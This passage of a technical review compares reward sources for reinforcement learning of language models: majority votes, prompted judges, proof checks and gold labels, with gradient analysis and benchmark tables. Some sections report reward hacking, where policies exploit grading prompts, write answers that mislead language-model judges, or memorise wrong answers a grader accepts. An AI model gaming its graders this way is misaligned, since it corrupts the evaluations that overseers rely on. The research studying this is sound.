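where G_gold is the update from gold labels on the same samples and E is the part of the vote update at right angles to it. The number β is the shrinkage, the share of the gold update that the votes fail to deliver. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate. The misdirection R is the length of E divided by the length of G_gold. Together they determine the cosine between the two updates, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed:

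cosine = (1 − β) / √((1 − β)² + R²)

Misdirection depends on how the errors of different prompts add up. A hundred steps of equal length in unrelated directions end about ten steps from the start, while a hundred steps in the same direction end a hundred steps away. Error coherence measures where a label source lies between these extremes. It is the average alignment between the errors of two different prompts, and it is zero if the errors are unrelated. Gold gradients have a coherence of their own, because many problems reward the same skills. The formula for misdirection is

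R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

Here B is the number of prompts in the batch, and ε is the share with a wrong label. The typical size of one prompt's error is s_e, and that of its gold gradient is s_g; ρ_e is the coherence of the errors, and ρ_g is the coherence of the gold gradients.

Suppose 30% of 256 prompts have wrong labels and the gold coherence is 0.02. Assume also that the errors are unrelated and as large as the gold gradients, and that there is no shrinkage. Then R² = 0.3 / (1 + 255 × 0.02) = 0.3 / 6.1 ≈ 0.049, so the misdirection is about 0.22 and the cosine with the gold update is about 0.98. With 60% wrong labels, the cosine would still be about 0.95.

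The next table keeps the error rate at 30% and compares unrelated errors with errors that have a coherence of 0.1.

| Prompts per update | Unrelated errors: misdirection | Unrelated errors: cosine | Shared errors: misdirection | Shared errors: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| 1,024 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

A larger batch removes unrelated errors but not shared ones. The formula does not establish whether the errors of real votes are unrelated, so that has to be measured.

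### Measuring the direction of the update

Wilson, Huang and Huang stored a compressed gradient for every sample. They could then compute the update that any reward would have produced from the same samples. A direct comparison with gold would be too strict, since even two gold updates from different prompts are far from parallel. They therefore split the prompts at random into two halves and calculated three cosines: X between the vote update on one half and the gold update on the other, Y between the two gold updates, and Z between the two vote updates. The corrected cosine is

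X / √(Y × Z)

It estimates how closely the two updates would agree if the batch were unlimited. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it is 0.834 / √(0.842 × 0.831) ≈ 0.997. The estimate varies a little with the choice of random splits, and sampling error can push it slightly above 1.

| Model before training | Gold with gold (Y) | Vote with gold (X) | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
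| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

On all five models, the votes and the gold labels give gradients with the same average direction, within the precision of the data, though the Llama intervals are wide enough to allow a real difference of about 20 degrees. Direct measurements of gradient coherence on Qwen3-4B-Base are consistent with this. Gold gradients had a coherence of 0.022 on prompts with a correct majority and 0.0066 on prompts with a wrong one. The vote errors had coherences of 0.0004 and 0.0002 respectively, about the same as for a random reward.

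These comparisons leave out prompts whose samples were all right or all wrong, since gold labels give no signal there. On Qwen3-4B-Base, that removed 92 of 256 prompts. But a vote still rewards a wrong answer when the policy never finds the correct one. Adding these prompts back left the corrected cosine at 0.985 but raised the misdirection of the actual batch from 0.43 to 0.75. By the cosine formula, this lowers that batch's agreement with gold from about 0.93 to 0.89.

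Part of the shared direction may also have little to do with reasoning. At the first training step, a third of Qwen3-4B-Base's samples had no final answer that the program could extract. Gold labels and votes both give such samples a reward of 0, so both teach the policy to finish its answers in the required format.

### Error rate and error structure

Random errors are the simplest case. If a label source flips each gold reward with probability ε, the expected reward is ε + (1 − 2ε) × the gold reward. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the constant ε and leaves the gold update multiplied by 1 − 2ε. Flipping 20% of the rewards therefore shrinks the update to 60% of its size, on average, without changing its direction.

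Wilson, Huang and Huang also flipped rewards by a rule to separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their structure. They marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as correct, which pushes the policy toward brevity on every prompt. The table compares several rewards on the same samples from Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Reward | Share of rewards that differ from gold | Corrected cosine with gold |
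|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Gold, about 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Gold, about 20% flipped by the length rule | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Gold, about 30% flipped by the length rule | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Answer of one randomly chosen sample | 18.9% | 0.961 |
| Learned reward model | not applicable | 0.982 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for length | not applicable | 0.969 |
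| Self-certainty, unadjusted | not applicable | 0.902 |

Random flips left the direction intact, while the same number of errors from the length rule nearly destroyed it. The learned reward model and adjusted self-certainty were only slightly off, at about 11 and 14 degrees from gold. An ordinary majority-vote batch later in training was also about 14 degrees off. But batch noise changes direction at each step, while a systematic preference for confident answers can pull the same way throughout training. The gap for self-certainty was also larger on the two Llama models, where adjusted cosines were only 0.76–0.79.

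How close a reward's update stays to the gold update depends on the size of the reward's errors and their direction relative to the gold update, as well as on their coherence. The reward model's errors were more coherent than those of the 20% length rule (0.054 versus 0.043), yet the reward model's update stayed much closer to gold.

Errors have to cancel across prompts, because they rarely cancel within one prompt's group. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, used rule-based programs to check 24,998 groups of eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53, though differences in difficulty between prompts may explain part of it. Eight verdicts were therefore worth about as much as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7 independent ones. Errors are even more strongly correlated with majority voting, because a wrong majority answer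 determines every reward in the group. Training on more prompts can average out such mistakes, but sampling more answers per prompt won't.

Full training runs support the distinction between error rate and error structure. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add decimal numbers and introduced errors into a correct checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. Training collapsed when the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", even though very few answers triggered this error at first. Measuring the checker's errors before training can therefore miss a shared error that the policy rarely triggers until later.

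*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of reward errors, reaches a similar conclusion but also shows that random errors can harm training. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of the questions flipped, against 75.9% with correct rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped. The formula predicts only slower learning at that rate, so preserving the average direction does not guarantee a stable run.

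When wrong labels are the model's own wrong answers, they do some damage to training, but less than their number suggests. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that claims of robustness rest on random flips, which real checkers rarely make. Replacing the gold answer with a wrong answer that the model itself produces imitates majority-vote errors more closely. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* did this with the model's most frequent wrong answer, and test scores in most settings barely changed with up to 30% wrong labels. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% in mathematics and science, but Llama models got worse at 50%, as did Qwen models on graph problems. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Gupta and Joshi report that wrong answers from the model lowered scores by 1.5 points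 when they replaced 10% of the labels and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them.

### Where gold labels pull ahead

Similar updates did not lead to equally good models. Wilson, Huang and Huang trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 26 steps with either votes or gold labels, with the same 256 prompts at each step and 16 samples per prompt. Accuracy on the training problems was indistinguishable through step 15. After 20 steps, they tested both models on MATH-500, measuring the accuracy of single answers and maj@64, the accuracy of a vote over 64 samples.

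| MATH-500 result | Majority-vote training | Gold-label training |
|---|---|---|
| maj@64 (0.747 before training) | 0.772 | 0.845 |
| Gain in maj@64 | +0.026 | +0.099 |
| Gain in single-answer accuracy | +0.237 | +0.262 |

Training on majority-vote labels produced about 90% of the gain that gold labels did in single-answer accuracy, but only about a quarter of the gain in maj@64, the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers. It mostly taught the model to give in one attempt an answer it could already reach by voting.

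Training did correct some votes. On the hardest level of MATH-500, the untrained model's vote was wrong on 66 problems, and after 20 training steps it was right on 13 of them. That is 20%, compared with about 7% when the researchers only drew new samples. Almost none of the test problems were in the training data, so these corrections must have come from training on other problems.

Finite batches don't seem to explain why gold labels outperform self-labels, since doubling the batch to 512 prompts did not close the gap at step 10. Errors that build up across steps may explain part of the gap, but not all of it. Between steps 3 and 11, the average cosine between the errors of two different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.400 for gold gradients and 0.001 for a random reward. The accumulated error therefore grew slightly faster than unrelated errors would, but more slowly than the gold signal.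 The evidence is limited to one model and two runs per reward, and the second runs reached only the early steps.

### Why longer runs can still collapse

The errors cancel only while they stay unrelated. Once a policy has begun to answer 0 to every problem, every wrong vote rewards that same habit, and a larger batch does not help. Wilson, Huang and Huang measured the updates only up to step 20, while the most stable run of He and colleagues collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Even in Wilson, Huang and Huang's short run, the gap between the majority-vote reward and true accuracy had already grown from 0.09 to 0.15, while it stayed at about 0.09–0.10 with gold labels.

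Wrong labels seem to cause the collapse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on majority votes and saw the same rise and fall. The votes became less accurate before performance dropped, and training stayed stable when the researchers excluded every problem with a wrong majority vote. Wrong votes could still be harmless in a single early update and cause the collapse later, because small effects on the policy can change the next votes and gradually make their errors more alike.

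Wang and colleagues also found that correcting some wrong labels helps much more than correcting others. They measured the distance between the advantages computed from the vote and from the gold label. In the eight-sample example, where the vote penalises two correct answers, the distance is about 5.0. If the policy had answered 12 four times and never found the correct answer, the distance would be about 2.8. Getting gold labels for the problems with the largest distances prevented collapse, while getting the same number for random problems did not.

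Fresh and frozen votes involve a similar trade-off between short and long runs. At step 20, Wilson, Huang and Huang relabelled the policy's samples with frozen votes from the untrained model. The majority was correct on 33% of prompts, compared with 35% for fresh votes, but the frozen votes delivered only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98%. Over longer runs, however, Shafayat and colleagues found frozen votes more stable.

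He and colleagues trained on 32 problems with wrong votes, and training stayed stable. Errors cancelling out across a batch does not explain this result, because with so few problems the errors have little chance to cancel, and the same ones recur on every pass.

### Prompted judges

The reward model in Wilson, Huang and Huang's comparison is a small network trained to output a preference score. A prompted judge's errors could be more or less coherent than the reward model's. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have replicated the gradient measurements or repeated them with a prompted judge.

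The closest evidence comes from Yue and Vance (2026), who trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know" in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. One artificial grader accepted about 35% of all possible wrong answers, chosen without any pattern. After training, it accepted 83–85% of the models' wrong answers to the training questions but only 35–36% of their wrong answers to new questions. The models had memorised individual wrong answers that earned a reward, but had not learned to get wrong answers accepted on new questions.

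Grading errors about a whole category of questions did spread to new questions in that category. Of the 750 training questions, Llama correctly answered twelve about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Yue and Vance changed only the grader's verdicts on those twelve answers. When the grader accepted all of them, Llama later refused to answer 5% of new questions about former capitals that it had known the answers to before training. When the grader rejected all twelve, Llama refused 90% of those new questions.

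Real judges made this kind of error too. When Yue and Vance set four judges from different developers to accept only 35% of the untrained model's answers, the resulting Llama policies refused to answer 89–98% of the questions about former capitals they had known. The strict setting was partly responsible. At its default threshold, the Qwen3.5-9B judge caused no such refusals, but it accepted so many wrong answers that the policy never learned to abstain.

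Labels from the policy's own votes mostly avoided the problem. Yue and Vance drew 32 samples per question from the untrained model and accepted the most frequent answer if at least 20 samples agreed. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Across six combinations of model and question set, this worked almost as well as using the answer key, with an average difference of 0.2 points on a 100-point scale. The exception was Qwen on TriviaQA, where training on the votes scored 3.4 points lower than training on the answer key. Qwen was so overconfident on these questions that even answers shared by 29 of the 32 samples were right only half the time. The votes therefore rewarded guessing on many questions, and the policy learned to answer nearly everything.

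## Comparisons on questions with a checkable answer

Maths problems with known answers allow the cleanest comparison of label sources. Researchers can hide the answers during training, let a judge or the policy supply the labels, then use the hidden answers to test the result. For a fair comparison, the runs must use the same policy, prompts, samples per prompt and number of training steps, so that only the reward differs.

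Two further runs put the results on a scale. One trains on gold labels and shows how much the policy can gain from correct rewards. The other rewards answers at random and shows how much it gains from training alone. A label source's real contribution is its share of the gap between the two:

share = (gain with the label source − gain with random rewards) / (gain with gold labels − gain with random rewards)

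A result from a single run can also be due to chance or hold only for one developer's models. Of the 46 training studies Gupta and Joshi reviewed, 44 used a Qwen model. They recommend repeating runs with different random seeds, testing more than one model family, and including random rewards as a baseline.

### Gains from random rewards

Random rewards contain no information about correctness, so they might be expected to teach the policy nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed that this is not always true. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, and Shao and colleagues reported these gains on MATH-500:

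| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct format only | 13.8 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Incorrect labels | 24.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Gold labels | 29.1 |

Majority voting seems to achieve 93% of the gain from gold labels. If the gains are measured from the random-reward run instead, the share is 74% (5.7/7.7). With random rewards, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and even the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

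*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to GRPO's clipping rule. Random rewards should raise each token's probability about as often as they lower it, but clipping upsets this balance. The rule typically blocks further change once a token's probability has moved by 20% in the direction of the reward. A token with a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, so the rule can only limit decreases. Tokens that were already likely therefore become likelier. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this strengthened a tendency to reason in the style of computer code, which happened to help with maths.

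Other researchers suspect that the model's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the random-reward gains on the Qwen model but not on a Llama model. It also found that the official chat template sharply lowers the accuracy of untrained Qwen models, which makes later gains look larger. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar concern about the starting scores reported in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*.

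*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change how widely the policy spreads its probabilities. It also argues that the paper's training data did not overlap with Qwen's. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unresolved.

The effect of random rewards can differ in size between policies, so each policy needs its own random-reward run. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, only five billion training tokens apart, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, and the outcomes differed.

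### A judge with both controls

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, included both control runs. Their November 2026 study trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on 5,584 problems from MATH, using eight samples per problem for 100 steps. The main judge was a version of Qwen3.8-27B that their company had trained to choose among listed options. It read a problem and an answer, without a reference, and gave a probability p that the final answer was correct. The researchers averaged this probability over both orders of the options and then adjusted it:

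r = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

They fitted the calibration parameters a and b on 1,024 labelled answers from other models and kept them fixed during training. With a = 1.04 and b = −0.56, a raw probability of 0.80 becomes a reward of 0.71. The judge had no access to the answer key, but calibrating it required gold labels for other answers.

A second run used the ordinary Qwen3.8-27B as the judge, with the same prompt and the same adjustment procedure.

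| Reward | MATH-500 accuracy | Gain over the untrained policy (72.2%) | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.8% | +0.65 | 0% |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | +3.35 | 66% |
| Specially trained judge | 76.8% | +4.65 | 98% |
| Gold labels | 76.9% | +4.75 | 100% |

The gain from random labels is close to zero here, so the judges' labels probably account for most of the improvement. The specially trained judge and the gold labels also both lengthened the policy's answers, from 837 tokens to about 1,050. The other runs barely changed the length.

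The difference between the two judges is less clear. The 95% interval for the difference between their policies runs from −0.5 to +3.1 points, and each reward had only one training run. Testing the same checkpoint twice gave scores almost a point apart.

The specially trained judge was better at ranking answers. When a group contained exactly one correct answer, it ranked that answer first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the ordinary judge. But in 57% of all groups, the eight answers were either all correct or all wrong, so better ranking could not help.

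Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that the policy had solved at most three times in eight attempts. Training with the judge, which now gave partial credit for correct early steps, raised MATH-500 accuracy to 74.1%. Gold labels raised it to 75.3%, a difference within the noise. But the judge had become overconfident. On average, it gave answers a 28% probability of being correct, when only 17% were. Its calibration data had covered problems of mixed difficulty, so the calibration did not suit a set on which most answers were wrong.

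The study shows that a judge about 15 times the size of the policy can nearly match gold labels in a short run. However, it has no self-label run, and majority votes have also come close to gold labels in short runs on other Qwen models. The judge's advantage over a majority vote, if any, is therefore unknown.

### A self-judge and a GPT-4o judge

In May 2025, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues tested both self-judging and an external judge in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*. For self-judging, a frozen copy of Qwen2.5-7B graded the policy's answers without a reference answer. They tried four grading prompts on Countdown, the puzzle that He and colleagues later used to test self-verification. The policy learned to exploit three of the prompts. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, it improved by about 20%, as it did when a program checked the answers.

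Simonds and colleagues then tried calculus, having the model generate 9,000 practice integrals, solve them and grade its own solutions. It scored 43% on the 2025 qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, which they report as an 8% improvement. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o judged a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned from DeepSeek's reasoning model, and that version's score rose from 50% to 67%.

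The policies were different, so the larger gain doesn't establish that GPT-4o was the better judge. The distilled policy may have had more ability for training to bring out. The exam also has only 20 problems, so a gain of 17 points is three or four problems. Separating the effect of the judge from that of the policy would have required having GPT-4o judge the first policy too, or having the distilled policy judge itself.

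The experiment shows that a judge can train a policy that is better at the task than the judge itself. The judge, GPT-4o, scored only 42% on the exam. Integrals are well suited to this arrangement because differentiating a proposed answer is usually easier than finding it.

### A judge and a majority vote on the same policies

Chen and colleagues' April 2026 test of their method, JURY-RL, is a closer match. They trained three policies with GRPO on the same 7,500 MATH problems, with eight samples per problem. One baseline used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as an external judge, which marked each answer true or false without seeing a reference answer. Another baseline had the same model solve each problem and treated its answer as correct.

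The table averages the published accuracies on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500, GSM8K and AMC.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.2% | 27.6% | 29.7% |
| Self-certainty | 33.0% | 27.4% | 44.0% |
| Token entropy | 37.3% | 26.0% | 44.2% |
| Majority vote | 34.9% | 31.4% | 43.1% |
| 72B judge | 37.3% | 31.4% | 43.8% |
| 72B model's own answer as the label | 39.1% | 33.2% | 45.6% |
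| JURY-RL (vote plus proof) | 39.1% | 32.8% | 46.9% |
| Gold labels | 38.7% | 32.0% | 48.4% |

The 72B judge had little advantage over majority votes from policies of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. It led by 2.4 points on the smallest policy and 0.7 points on the largest, and tied on Llama.

The ranking also depends on the measure. Chen and colleagues report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. On this measure, majority voting scored higher than the judge on both Qwen policies (52.5% to 50.4% and 61.5% to 54.0%), while the judge scored higher on Llama (45.9% to 42.2%). Training with the judge reduced Qwen2.5-7B's pass@k from its initial 56.8%.

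Another result in the paper suggests that differences of one or two points mean little. One variant of JURY-RL gave the majority-vote answer a reward of 1 whether or not the proof succeeded. By the paper's formulas, this is the same reward as plain majority voting, but the variant averaged 26.7% on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 31.3% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 34.9% and 43.1% for plain voting. The gap more likely arose because similar runs collapsed at different times. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the reinforcement of unproven answers, but plain voting reinforces them too.

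There may also have been little for the judge to correct. At five checkpoints of a Qwen2.5-7B run, only 5.4–9.3% of groups had a wrong majority answer and a correct answer among the other samples. A judge can replace a wrong majority answer with a correct one only in these groups. When every sample is wrong, a judge can still help by rejecting them all, but this judge often failed to do so. On the training set, 24% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

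All three policies scored 1.8 or 1.9 points higher when the 72B model solved the problems than when it judged the answers. Each difference is small compared with the variation between runs, though the direction is consistent.

### Adding a proof to the vote

To test the majority answer, JURY-RL uses one language model to translate the problem and answer into Lean, a second to check the translation, and a third to try to write a proof. Lean then checks the proof. If the proof passes, every sample with that answer gets a reward of 1.

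If it fails, the method slightly penalises the majority answer and rewards the most common of the remaining answers. In the eight-sample example, if Lean cannot confirm the majority answer, 12, GRPO gives the samples these advantages:

| Final answer | Advantage of each sample |
|---|---|
| 15 | +1.46 |
| 12 | −0.04 |
| 9 or 7 | −1.37 |

Here the update favours the correct answer, 15. It could just as easily favour a popular wrong answer, especially if 12 had been correct but hard to prove. Giving no reward after a failed proof worked somewhat less well, with average accuracies of 36.1%, 31.1% and 45.7%.

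The complete check was more selective than the judge. On the training set, 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 75.9% for the judge. However, it accepted only 88.0% of the correct answers, while the judge accepted 96.1%. Lean does not accept invalid proofs, so the check's wrong acceptances came mainly from faulty translations.

Chen and colleagues say that JURY-RL beat gold labels in average maths accuracy on all three policies, but their scores for the individual tests show gold labels 1.5 points ahead on Qwen2.5-7B. The experiment had no random-reward run, so it is also unclear how much of any gain came from the labels. The results support adding an outside check to a vote, but they don't settle whether judges are better than self-labels, because the check was a proof checker, which differs too much from a prompted judge.

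### Models that solve instead of judging

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, July 2026) studied the use of other models as independent solvers. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem, and several methods each chose one of the 12. In self-scoring, Qwen3-235B rated each solution from 0 to 10. Self-consistency took a majority vote over the 12 answers. For cross-model agreement, each model on a panel of three (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) solved the problem once without seeing the candidates, and the method chose the candidate whose answer matched the most panel members' answers. An oracle that always picks a correct candidate if there is one gave the upper limit.

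| Selection method | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-scoring | 30.0% | 93.2% | 62.2% | 26.3% |
| Self-consistency | 36.7% | 95.2% | 65.4% | 33.3% |
| Cross-model agreement | 56.7% | 96.6% | 72.6% | 35.9% |
| Oracle | 56.7% | 98.6% | 79.1% | 53.0% |

On AIME 2024, the panel chose a correct solution whenever the candidates included one. The test has only 30 problems, so the scores represent 9, 11, 17 and 17 correct selections. However, the panel also led self-consistency by 20 points in the same comparison with candidates from DeepSeek-V3.2. On other benchmarks, the panel closed less of the gap between self-consistency and the oracle, about 53% on OlympiadBench and 13% on GPQA.

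The panel contributed three new attempts by strong models and did not judge anything, so these results do not show that external judges beat self-labels. Liu did not test what would happen if those models graded the candidates. The self-scoring method was also simple, and comparing solutions in pairs might have worked better.

Liu compared self-consistency, a vote among the original model's answers, with four external models trained to grade solutions. None of the four beat self-consistency on GPQA, and only AceMath-72B beat it on MATH-500, by 95.6% to 95.2%. On AIME 2024, two did better and two did worse. A separate grading model is therefore not always more accurate than a vote.

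### When different models make the same mistake

Agreement is informative if models make different mistakes. Liu measured the correlation between two solvers' errors, which is high if they tend to fail on the same problems. Unlike error coherence, this measure does not involve training. The correlation averaged 0.68 between repeated samples from one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes and 0.47 between models from different families.

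The average advantage of mixing families did not hold on every benchmark. Models from the same family had lower correlations than models from different families on GSM8K, GPQA and AIME 2025, and higher ones on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Using a different model had a more consistent effect than using a different family. External judges also share errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

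Two models can fail on the same problem and still give different answers, in which case the disagreement reveals that something is wrong. Shared wrong answers are more dangerous. Liu calls the rate at which the whole panel agrees on one the shared-error floor, and in the simplest case estimates it as

floor = s^M × E[(1 − p)^M]

M is the number of models, and p is the chance that a model answers a problem correctly, which varies with the problem's difficulty. E is the average over problems. s is the chance that a model's wrong answer is the one other mistaken models tend to give.

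Suppose four models are each right 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. In Liu's model, all four fail on 12.3% of problems, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. They all give the same wrong answer on 0.8% of problems if s is 0.5, and on 8.1% if s is 0.9.

The measured floor was zero on both AIME tests and 0.4% on MATH-500. It was 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, where ten answer options make coincidences more likely. Liu concludes that shared errors are rare in mathematics and more common in science, but the rate on OlympiadBench's maths problems was 4.0%, higher than on GPQA.

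Many unanimous labels can also be wrong even when the floor is low. The panel was unanimous on only 13.1% of GPQA questions, and 23% of those answers did not match the reference. Liu examined these six mismatches and found that two were correct answers in an unexpected format. In one of the others, all four models gave an energy per mole, while the reference gave it per gram. A fifth model that also answered per mole would not have revealed the mismatch.

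### Panel answers as training labels

Liu also used the panel's answers to train smaller policies. For each of 6,000 GSM8K problems, the policy wrote eight solutions. Liu kept up to two solutions whose answers matched the label and fine-tuned the policy on them. The panel consisted of Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Mathstral-7B, and the self-labels were majority votes over the policy's own samples.

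| Source of labels | 1.5B policy, MATH-500 | 1.5B policy, GSM8K | 7B policy, MATH-500 | 7B policy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's majority vote | +1.5 | −2.3 | +9.0 | +3.7 |
| Panel's majority answer | +4.5 | −1.3 | +8.5 | +5.7 |
| Gold labels | +5.5 | +0.3 | +10.5 | +1.7 |

Training the 1.5B policy on the panel's labels produced most of the MATH-500 gain that gold labels produced, and three times the gain from self-labels. Liu's explanation is that a weak policy repeats its systematic errors, while the panel makes different ones. But every panel member was larger than this policy and two were maths specialists, so the panel's better answers could explain the gain even if its independence from the policy didn't help. For the 7B policy, the panel was no longer made up of larger models, and self-labels did slightly better than the panel's on MATH-500. Testing a panel of models no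 stronger than the policy would help separate the two explanations.

The differences are also uncertain. The three-point advantage on the 1.5B policy is 15 of 500 problems, and each result comes from one training run. On GSM8K, the 7B policy gained least from gold labels, even though the training problems came from that dataset, which suggests that chance can move these scores by a few points. The 7B policy was a base model, so some of its improvement may have come from learning to present answers properly. A random-reward run would have helped measure this. Each policy also trained on one fixed set of its own solutions, so the experiment doesn't test whether either kind of label would stay reliable as the policy changed.

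## Comparisons on open-ended tasks

Medical advice, summaries and conversation have no answer key, so researchers usually compare trained policies by having another language model grade their answers. This grader may have the same biases as the judge that supplied the training rewards. Suppose the grader adds 0.3 points for every extra 100 words, and one of two training judges has the same bias. The policy trained with that judge writes answers that are 200 words longer than before and worth 5.0 points, but the grader gives them 5.6. The other policy's answers stay the same length and are worth 5.3, which is the score they get. The grader therefore ranks the worse policy first, and adding more test questions won't correct the ranking.

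The choice of grader can change results by several points. *How2Everything* (2026) trained three models with GRPO to write how-to instructions, then measured the gains with three graders: its own judge, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen3-4B gained 13.2 points when graded by the study's own judge, but only about 9.2 when graded by either of the others. Olmo-3-7B-Think gained 10.6 points with the study's judge, 11.1 with GPT-5 and 6.8 with Gemini. All three graders showed that training helped, but the measured gain for each of these models varied by about four points, more than the one or two points that often separate two label sources.

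Using a different model as the grader does not fully solve the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, used them to train policies, and tested the policies with GPT-OSS-120B. Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring got very high test scores, but they had learned to write answers that mislead language-model judges. The same answers misled GPT-4.1, the grader for the Arena-Hard benchmark, where a Llama-3.1-8B policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both graders come from OpenAI, so a grader from another developer might have been harder to mislead.

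### Early results with human graders

In an early Google study, *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by having people compare the trained policies. They trained the smallest PaLM 2 model to summarise Reddit posts and hold helpful conversations. In the standard method, as in *Constitutional AI*, a labeller model compared answers, and a separate reward model learned from those comparisons and scored the policy's answers during training. In direct scoring, a simpler method, the labeller rated each new answer from 1 to 10.

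The table shows how often people preferred the trained policy to the version before reinforcement learning.

| Source of the reward | Summaries | Helpful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, through a reward model | 73% | 64% |
| Large labeller, through a reward model | 71% | 63% |
| Labeller of the policy's size, through a reward model | 68% | not tested |
| Labeller of the policy's size, direct scoring | 74% | 66% |

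The large labeller agreed with human preferences on 78.0% of summary pairs and the small one on only 62.7%. This 15-point difference in accuracy led to a three-point difference in win rate, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Having the small labeller score summaries directly more than closed that three-point gap. People also preferred the resulting policy's summaries in 60% of comparisons with the policy trained using a reward model based on the small labeller's labels. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward model lost information from the labels and became outdated as the policy changed.

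These results favour small labellers but don't establish that size is unimportant, because the study did not include direct scoring with the large labeller, which might have done better still. The small labeller for summaries was also related to the policy but not identical to it, because the policy had already been fine-tuned on Reddit summaries. Only the conversation experiment was a true case of self-judging, with the same checkpoint as both labeller and starting policy.

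### A small policy with four different judges

Zhang, Lu and colleagues made a closer comparison in *Grad2Reward* (February 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with rubrics. By default, a frozen copy of the policy judged whether an answer met each criterion.

Ordinary GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. *Grad2Reward* instead estimates how much each token contributed to the judge's verdict. It computes the gradient g_t of the verdict's log-probability with respect to e_t, the list of numbers that represents token t inside the judge. The token's share of the reward is

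share_t = exp(g_t · e_t / τ) / Σ_k exp(g_k · e_k / τ)

where τ controls how concentrated the shares are. Each token then gets credit for its own share and for the shares of all later tokens. Suppose an answer has three tokens with shares of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the total reward is 1. Their credits are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, so a token written after the useful content gets little credit.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the policy and changed the judge. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct graded the trained policies on 500 questions from each dataset.

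| Training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 39.5 | 32.7 | 53.1 | 41.6 |
| *Grad2Reward*, frozen copy of the policy as judge | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.3 |
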